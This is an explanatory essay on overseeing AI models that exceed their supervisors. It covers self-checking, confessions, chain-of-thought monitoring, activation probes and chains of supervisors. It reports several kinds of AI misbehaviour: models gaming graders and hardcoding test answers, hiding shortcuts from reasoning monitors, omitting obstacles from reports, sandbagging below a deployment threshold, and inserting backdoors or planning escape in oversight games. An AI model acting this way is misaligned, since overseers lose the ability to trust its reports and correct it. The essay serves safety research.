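A worthless proof scores 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A perfect proof that the model recognises as perfect scores 1. The model's best strategy is therefore to find and fix as many faults as possible before submitting the proof.

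The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same procedure with 128 proofs, or 8,192 checks in the first round.

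Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, applies a similar cycle of writing, checking and revising to research. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it resolved four of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help and solved six of the ten First Proof problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, Nomos, that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam without revising its proofs in response to feedback. Nomos wrote many proofs in parallel, scored them and consolidated the results.

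These verifiers also have trouble with research proofs. In a case study from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.4 struggled to locate a well-hidden error in one of Aletheia's invalid proofs. It also failed to validate a sound proof in three attempts, because the proof relied on conventions that mathematicians leave unstated. When the researchers supplied the missing assumption and a sketch of the solution, the verifier withdrew a false alarm.

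### Finding the faulty step

A model that knows its answer is wrong still has to find the mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time. They used known answers to select the wrong solutions. Each model then looked for its first faulty step, discarded that step and everything after it, and continued from the step before. This improved results by 15–31%. The same procedure helped less when the reasoning was one continuous text.

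When a model restarted from a point before its first error, it was on average 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as when it restarted from a later point. Depending on the model, 36–90% of restarts went back far enough when the model wrote in separate steps, compared with 17–67% when it wrote continuous text. Three Claude models, not people, located the first error, so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than for judging how accurate either is.

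The researchers then withheld the known answers, so the models had to decide for themselves which solutions to revise. Over repeated rounds, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. Part of this decline is probably due to selection, because right answers that a model recognises leave the process at once, and later rounds contain the right answers it tends to misjudge. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) likewise finds that extra rounds of checking and repair often bring smaller gains or losses when the checks are unreliable.

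Overall, the models in Samanta and colleagues' trial corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. By the break-even formula, a procedure with these rates raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 73%, since 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.039) ≈ 0.73.

### Checking itself, its family and strangers

A developer can also use a model's verdicts to choose among new attempts instead of revising the first one. The model keeps answering until a verifier accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models as verifiers of their own answers, of answers from their own family and of answers from other families. They measured

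gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are right, 17 points above the model's own accuracy. If the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 3 points.

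Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of models in their own family, and most from checking those of other families. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. Training in reasoning improved the Qwen models as solvers and as judges of other families, but it also made them accept more of their own errors.

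Another possible reason, besides self-deception, is that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors have already passed one check by the same model, so a second check is less likely to catch them.

Verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and least with questions that depend on recalling facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found a similar pattern when models revised their answers. On logical formulas, where a model can check its solution by substituting it, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and made no right answers wrong. On a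 set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It also did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game in which players give one-word clues, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good.

### Does it carry over to fuzzy tasks?

Kumar, Chen and their colleagues rewarded their models by comparing answers with known correct ones or by running tests, and Shao and colleagues started from scores given by mathematicians. A developer might still hope that a model will learn from such tasks a general habit of checking its work carefully, and will apply it to tasks where nobody can supply a reward.

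Some evidence suggests that such habits carry over. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports on a model that repeatedly trained on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. Its score on harder problems rose from 45.5% to 51.2% when the researchers kept only solutions whose reasoning passed several checks, but fell to 41.4% without the checks. The benefit was smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where checks on arithmetic reveal less. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models that had learned to test alternatives in a rule-discovery game also became better at revising mathematics answers, though not every improvement was statistically significant. The researchers told these models that their first answers were wrong, which is the hardest thing to know on a fuzzy task.

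*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing fuzzy tasks. Its 1,000 problems include law essays and humanities questions as well as mathematics, and each has a checklist of about ten requirements for a good answer. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason on tasks with known answers, lost 0.1. When told which requirements they had missed, most large models scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

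This suggests that the models could write a much better answer but did not know what theirs lacked. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because telling a model which requirement it missed can give away part of the answer. Some models also made real progress on law without help, and newer models may do better. But training on checkable tasks had not given these models a general ability to correct themselves. The checklists were also a form of supervision, since they came from universities, examiners and reference answers.

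A developer could instead let a model generate its own rewards. In one common method, the model answers each question many times and earns a reward each time it gives the majority answer. This can work even when most majority answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The wrong answers varied so much that few of them matched a wrong majority answer, so the method correctly gave the rest no reward.

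The same review reports that such rewards eventually fail over longer training. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer 0 to every science question, which made every majority vote unanimous. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer.

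*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a partial defence. Mistaken rewards do limited harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because they largely cancel out over a batch of questions, but they do lasting harm if they share a direction. Outside information can also prevent the collapse. In studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, checking the majority answers with Lean proofs worked almost as well as using the correct answers. In another study, known answers to 20% of the problems were enough, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully. On a fuzzy task, a developer has no proof checker and may not be able to buy reliable answers.

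### Errors in the standard

Suppose a model has calculated 100 payslips and got 20 wrong. Five contain arithmetic slips. The other 15 are wrong because the model counts a shift that runs past midnight as two days, whereas the firm counts it as one. If the model reviews its work with perfect care, it will find the five slips but pass the other 15, because they follow its own rule. Accuracy can't rise above 85%, however many times the model repeats the review. If the model had followed the firm's rule on one payslip by accident, the review would change that payslip and make it wrong.

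The model cannot detect the mistaken rule by checking its answers against that rule. It needs something that conflicts with the rule, such as a driver's complaint or the firm's written policy. Training the model on its own majority answers makes the problem worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. DeepSeek's method has a milder form of the same weakness. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels, and a proof counted as correct if repeated checks found no valid fault. Quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but a proof with a fault that the verifier consistently missed would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

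A further problem with subjective work is that a model's standard may be partly a matter of taste. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. The revisions did less to make translations faithful to the original, and they moved the text towards the reviser's way of writing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that repeatedly revised text quickly settles into a form the model prefers. A supervisor who sees the changes stop could wrongly conclude that no errors remain.

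Defenders of self-correction reply that many errors are slips, and that models can repair more of them than they usually do. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often recovered without being prompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in a user's message. According to a summary of the results in Petrova and Vejsiu's *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), 14 open models failed to correct their own errors 64.5% of the time on average, although they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" reduced these failures by 89.3%.

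They can also reply that a model has more than one standard for judging its work. A model doing payroll may apply the wrong rule for night shifts and still notice that the hours it paid for don't match the hours on the timesheet. *BiVerify* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics by combining a check that works backwards from the answer with one that follows the reasoning forwards. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%, and the combination beat either check alone. The method can expose a mistaken belief if the two checks disagree, but not if both rely on that belief, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

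These replies are a good reason to have a model review its work before a supervisor sees it, at least on tasks where it fixes more errors than it introduces. The supervisor is still needed, though. If everything the model has learned is consistent with counting a night shift as two days, someone at the haulage firm has to tell it that this is wrong.

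## Errors the model knows about and does not report

When a model conceals an error, a weak supervisor only has to obtain information the model already has, which may take far less skill than finding the fault unaided. For example, the model might give the haulage owner payroll code that only returns the figure a test expects. Once the owner learns that the program returns a fixed figure, they can confirm this by entering a different shift.

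Information about these errors might come from the model's report, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its activations. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that developers can usually catch today's models when they misbehave deliberately, for example because the models admit it or reveal it in their reasoning. Faults that a model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch.

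### Rewarding an admission

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to disclose a failure. If disguising a failed program sometimes fools the grader, a model that admits the program doesn't work loses the reward it could have gotten. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to let a model admit failures without losing reward. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a confession that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

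OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of instruction-breaking answers that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

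A model could also lie in its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward. In its example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours tricking the grader. A false confession might also trick its judge half the time. But an honest one can point to the line of code that cheats, and confirming a single fault is much easier than searching a whole program for faults. If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, an honest confession earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a false one.

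OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

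The argument holds only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false claims of success. If the judge could never find a fault unaided, it might accept a false claim of success almost every time, and admitting the fault would then earn the model hardly any extra reward. The incentive to confess could therefore be weakest when the model is furthest ahead of the judge. OpenAI's tests do not settle this, because the researchers knew which misbehaviour they were looking for.

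Most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. For example, a model that mistakenly counts an overnight shift as two days would sincerely report that it had followed the overtime rule. Barak and colleagues also found that confession training appeared to worsen results on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases where it failed to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

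An owner who reads a confession can reject the program or ask for a repair. The developer is less free to use the confession in training, because lowering the reward for every answer the model confesses to would again give the model a reason to hide its errors. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to reveal misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that the developer switches off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's behaviour. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit hidden objectives. This is encouraging for a weak supervisor, who could supply the simple questions.

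### When training leaves honesty to chance

Most training on checkable tasks rewards right answers and ignores what the model reports about wrong ones. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must reach a target from four numbers, such as 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. They repeated the same reinforcement learning many times, changing only random details such as the order of the problems. The two small models had learned to report failures before this training, while the largest model had an instruction to do so in its prompt.

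| Model | Repeated runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34.0–49.0% | 25.7–90.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 37.5–49.2% | 7.2–90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30.2–61.9% | 5.6–62.8% |

The admission figures come from a conservative automatic detector. When people read the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, they put the range of admission rates at 17–100%. For the smallest Qwen model, the average admission rate fell only slightly after training, from 68% to 63%, and half the runs ended above the starting rate, so training had mainly made the behaviour unpredictable. In the same 20 runs, the model falsely claimed success in 9–28% of its failures; otherwise it either admitted the failure or did not mention it.

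The instability also appeared outside admissions. When the researchers taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule about when to say it, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers after further training. With a marker in the prompt that determined when to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. They applied the penalty only to answers that were wrong and properly formatted. It lowered the share of problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved and slightly raised the share for a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who doesn't use this penalty cannot infer from a stable score that a retrained model will be as candid as the previous one.

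A model that does not report a failure may not have recognised it. In the game, inserting the blank line that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent, but adding a message that a checker had rejected the answer did not make them more consistent. The model's reporting therefore depended on more than evidence of failure. Feng and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their results whether the model missed its error or noticed it and left it out.

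Omissions also occur in the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions are especially wasteful when the supervisor is weak. The haulage owner could find a missing timesheet in minutes, but has no reason to look for it unless the model reports it missing.

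### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor who could not find a cheat in a program may still understand the model's written plan to cheat. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

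A developer who can detect cheating in a model's reasoning can penalise it there during training. *CoT Monitoring* found that this could produce better-behaved and more capable agents if the training pressure was low. But suppose that a successful shortcut gets a reward of 1, an honest failure gets 0, and the developer subtracts a penalty c whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the reasoning mentions then gets 1 − c, which is worse than an honest failure if c is greater than 1. A shortcut that the reasoning does not mention still gets 1, so it remains the best option however large c is.

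Google found this pattern in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety card for the model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

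If those features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took about 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

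A source of evidence is useful because it varies with what a supervisor wants to know. Training on it directly can change the evidence without changing the behaviour, which leaves the model uncorrected and the supervisor without a reliable way to tell. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources out of training. These can then serve as an independent check, provided they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers train on.

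Models are trained to produce confessions, but this training rewards disclosure instead of penalising it. Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a complement to written reasoning. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, but their fixed format may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In an early comparison, monitors often did worse with a confession than with the reasoning, though in some tests a confession improved the result. Many of these tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not the kind of fault that confession training targets.

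### How long written reasoning will remain useful

*Loss of Oversight* draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It describes written reasoning as the most informative signal monitors have, but one under significant pressure. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the report's position that existing methods largely work on today's models but rely on properties that future models may lack. The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to designs that reason entirely in internal states, which would leave monitors no written reasoning to read. They also disagreed about whether models trained to be honest will stay honest in real use.

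Some of this decline was measurable by December 2026. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less dependable as evidence under adversarial tests. It describes keeping such reasoning monitorable as a core research goal.

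### Probing internal states

A linear probe looks for evidence in the model's activations, so it does not depend on what the model chooses to write. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that models do not put into words, the probe for a given layer computes

s = w · h / κ + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, κ is a fixed number that keeps the scale manageable, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Researchers choose w and b by fitting the scores to transcripts they have labelled false or honest, and leave the language model unchanged. With two activations of 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, κ = 1 and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns this into a 69% probability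 that the text contains a falsehood. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, and *Telling FIBS* fits probes to six layers.

A supervisor can also ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No" for it, and apply a probe to the activations that follow. This method, one of those tested in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), gives the supervisor a self-report that does not depend on the model's choice of words.

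Running a probe takes little compute and no skill at the task. A high score would give the haulage owner a reason to distrust the report that the payroll program is finished. It would not show which line is faulty or how to fix it, so the owner would still need a confession, a critic or a programmer. A probe for deception would also miss an honest mistake, such as applying the wrong overtime rule.

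It can also be hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that in earlier work, probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on unfamiliar cases of strategic deception. The score is again the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper also examines probes for the truth itself, including on a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded false answers. Probes fitted only to cases where the model had answered as it should scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted to a mixture of those cases and deceptive ones scored 1.000.

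A score near zero means that the information was present but the probe's readings were almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained only on truthful answers can learn to track either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are always the same. If it learns to track the model's answer, it will be wrong whenever the model lies. A developer who saw only the low score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it, when the problem was the choice of the probe's training examples.

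To choose better examples, researchers need cases of deception in which they know the truth. They can produce these by instructing a model to lie, but lies that a model learned to tell for a reward may look different internally. Further training may also change how a model represents the concepts a probe relies on. Probes on different models share many of their errors, so adding probes on other models does not guarantee independent evidence. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but consider methods based on internal states too immature to make up for a loss of written reasoning. AISI's December assessment similarly concludes that no other method can yet fully replace written reasoning.

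## Chains of supervisors, and who checks the last model

When people can no longer follow what a strong model is doing, they may still be able to follow a smaller one and use it as a supervisor. Nested supervision repeats this step. People check model 1, which is weak enough for them to assess. Once they trust it, model 1 helps them check the slightly stronger model 2, model 2 helps with model 3, and so on. The gap between each model and the next can be small even if the last model is far more capable than any person. But people cannot check that last model directly, so their trust in it depends on every step before it.

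The idea goes back to two 2018 proposals. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe iterated amplification. A person divides a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The developer then trains a new model to produce the combined answer by itself. In the next round the new model answers the parts, so the person can take on harder questions. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, uses models to help people assess other models' work. For example, a developer might train one model to find dates that a payroll program handles wrongly and another to compare the program with employment law. With help from both, a person can give more accurate rewards to the model that writes the program, and that model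 may later help people assess something harder.

A chain of supervisors works only if every step does. If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of producing a trustworthy model, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Five reviewers of a single answer have better odds, because only one of them has to find the error.

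The steps may not be independent, since models tend to share errors. Five steps that always succeeded or failed together would all succeed 90% of the time, but the five checks would give people no more assurance than one.

### Oversight as a game

A developer can make each step safer by making it smaller, but that means taking more steps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how to balance the two. It treats each step as a game in which a strong model, called the Houdini, tries to get past a supervisor, called the Guard.

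They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the supervisor's rating is G and the strong model's is H, the supervisor wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A supervisor with an equal rating wins 50% of the time, one who is 200 points behind wins 24%, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

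Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For each game, the researchers also calculate the model's skill as supervisor and as the strong model. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with its general rating, and level off once no better play is possible. This pattern appeared in a counting game where two players take turns to count up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and skill levelled off once the programs found the winning strategy, which is to stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16.

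The slope of the rising part determines how much a lead in general ability helps in the game. With a slope of 0.5, a 400-point lead in general ability adds only 200 points in the game.

Suppose that the slope is 1 for both players and that the last model is 800 points above the first supervisor. Suppose also that the game favours supervisors, so that one with the same general ability as its opponent has a 400-point advantage. The formula then gives:

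| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best, because adding more raises the success rate at each step only slowly. Even a supervisor facing a model of equal general ability loses one game in eleven. A chain of 20 steps is no better than a single step. Engels and colleagues prove that, in games that strongly favour the supervisor, the best number of steps approaches the total gap times ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points.

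Without the 400-point advantage, a single step works better than splitting the gap, but it succeeds 1% of the time. Nested supervision therefore needs tasks on which catching a model is easier than evading the supervisor.

### Four games and their predictions

Engels and colleagues tried four games with 15 language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge acts as the supervisor. In the code game, the strong model adds a backdoor to a program, which is a hidden fault that makes the program go wrong on an input the model chooses but still lets it pass its tests. The supervisor inspects the code. In the wargame, a model at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a second model tries to contain it. A third model narrates the events and decides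 who won.

| Game | Supervisor's skill as general ability rises | Strong model's skill as general ability rises | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These predictions use the best number of steps for each game. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The flat line for debaters is still encouraging, since it suggests that more capable debaters did not get better at misleading the judge. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on another, neither side improved much.

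Predicted success was lowest in the wargame, even though supervisors there improved with general ability and their opponents hardly did. This suggests that the supervisors started too far behind for a favourable slope to be enough. In the code game, by contrast, supervisors start ahead but the strong models catch up. More capable models did better there mainly because their backdoors worked more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from less capable models.

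The researchers' online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although the paper predicts that debate will stay near 50%. The models' general ratings in the summary ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than any between them. The researchers did not run an actual chain, and they extrapolated the percentages from fitted lines.

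The games also simplify the adversary. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, but a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it. The debaters opposed each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and real attacks can be spread over several files. The wargame depended on its narrator, and the narrator introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games. Planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

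A supervisor that wins a game by finding a backdoor has caught one bad program, but to complete a step in the chain, the developer still has to correct the model and then trust it to supervise a stronger one. The formula also multiplies the probabilities as if the games were independent, even though a model that slipped past its supervisor would judge its successor.

Developers would also have to repeat this process with each new generation of models. If a chain fails with probability p and one failure means permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after k generations is (1 − p)ᵏ. That chance falls below one half after seven generations if the risk is 10% per generation, and after 69 if it is 1%. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this "control half-life", and for comparison they cite the US limit on the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor, which is one in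 10,000 per year.

### A supervisor that only supervises

When each model in a chain supervises the next, a supervisor's skill depends on its general ability. A developer could instead train a model specifically to supervise. That model would not have to be the strongest overall, just as an auditor does not have to be able to run the company. Engels and colleagues see some support for this approach in the debate results, where the judges' skill mattered more than the debaters'.

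*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out a plan for such a model at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. The oversight model would first train on the results of a very large number of experiments on the subject model, which is the model it will oversee. Each experiment changes something, such as the prompt, the training data or the activations, and measures the effect. The oversight model would then practise on harder questions whose answers a program can verify, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language.

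Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the subject model deliberately does worse when it recognises a test. The oversight model writes a short program to check this. The program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each one to the subject model twice, once with the label "SAFETY EVAL" in front of it. Another model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a suspicious gap. The oversight model has to predict which kinds of task produce such a gap, and anyone can run the program to see whether the prediction was right.

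Unlike most of the other methods, this training needs no human labels. Running the program gives the correct answer, even if the subject model is more capable than every person involved. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question can take this form.

The answer is correct only about what the program measures. In the example, a gap shows that another model's ratings fell. If the subject model's work is too advanced for the rating model to judge, the program could miss a real drop in quality or report a false one. The plan also covers only questions that someone thinks to ask, and someone has to judge whether the program captures the original question, much as mathematicians judge whether a Lean statement matches the conjecture.

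Using such a supervisor to train the subject model would add another risk, because the model could learn to do whatever a fixed supervisor misses. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, gave an analogy from Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. The supervisor would therefore have to keep improving along with the model.

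### Models as judges of alignment research

Every step in a chain also needs a training method that works for the new model. Developers hope AI models will find many of these methods, and somebody will then have to decide which ones to use.

Models already do well when they can measure their progress with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision in April could also check their progress against a score.

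Choosing a research direction is a fuzzy task. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two of them scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored lower.

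The results are imprecise because there were only 92 pairs. Guessing every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's score is at the edge of what luck could produce, and scores somewhat below 50% may also be luck. The labels are not ground truth, since people disagreed with them on almost a quarter of the pairs. But there is no sign that the models' judgment improved along with their other abilities between August and November.

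The two kinds of result are compatible. An agent can search for the training method that most reduces a known failure, but the supervisor of model 3 has to decide which failures to measure in model 4. If models also make that choice, an error could pass through several generations while each model scores well.

Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others launched in June 2026, wants to automate alignment research but is not confident that this will work in time, even if the models are not working against their developers. Its founders expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch because so much depends on research judgment. They plan to alternate between theory and experiment, so that a false idea has to pass two different kinds of test. They also think models can make faster progress on theory, because a machine can check a proof. But the proofs will be about simplified versions of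 the problem, so even a formally checked proof will need support from experiments.

### Past human level

Researchers who expect models to surpass people agree that no current supervision method is known to work once that happens. They disagree about what can be inferred from the behaviour of today's models, who could develop the missing methods, and whether development of the models should continue in the meantime.

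Irving expects a "phase shift" at around human level. Developers now train models mostly on tasks where people can recognise bad work, so all the evidence that training produces well-behaved models comes from such tasks. Irving recalls debating this with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, around 2018. He says Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as it grew. Irving is less confident, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a question-answering model at DeepMind. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements in factual answers, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

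Irving thinks AI companies are relying on character training, models that help supervise their own training, and close monitoring. He says this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He points out that a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise all its predecessors safely, but developers have to build the models in the opposite order. He also doubts that current experiments are close enough to the real case. Current models lose accuracy after a few turns of arguing back and forth, but people can debate for hours, and a superintelligent model presumably could too.

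In his hopeful scenario, a model that is close enough to well behaved would guide its successor to behave even better. The alternative is that each generation makes its supervisor's faults worse. Suppose each generation adds one unit of fault of its own. If it also inherits half of its supervisor's fault, the total never exceeds 2 units. If it inherits one and a half times that fault, the total passes 100 by the tenth generation.

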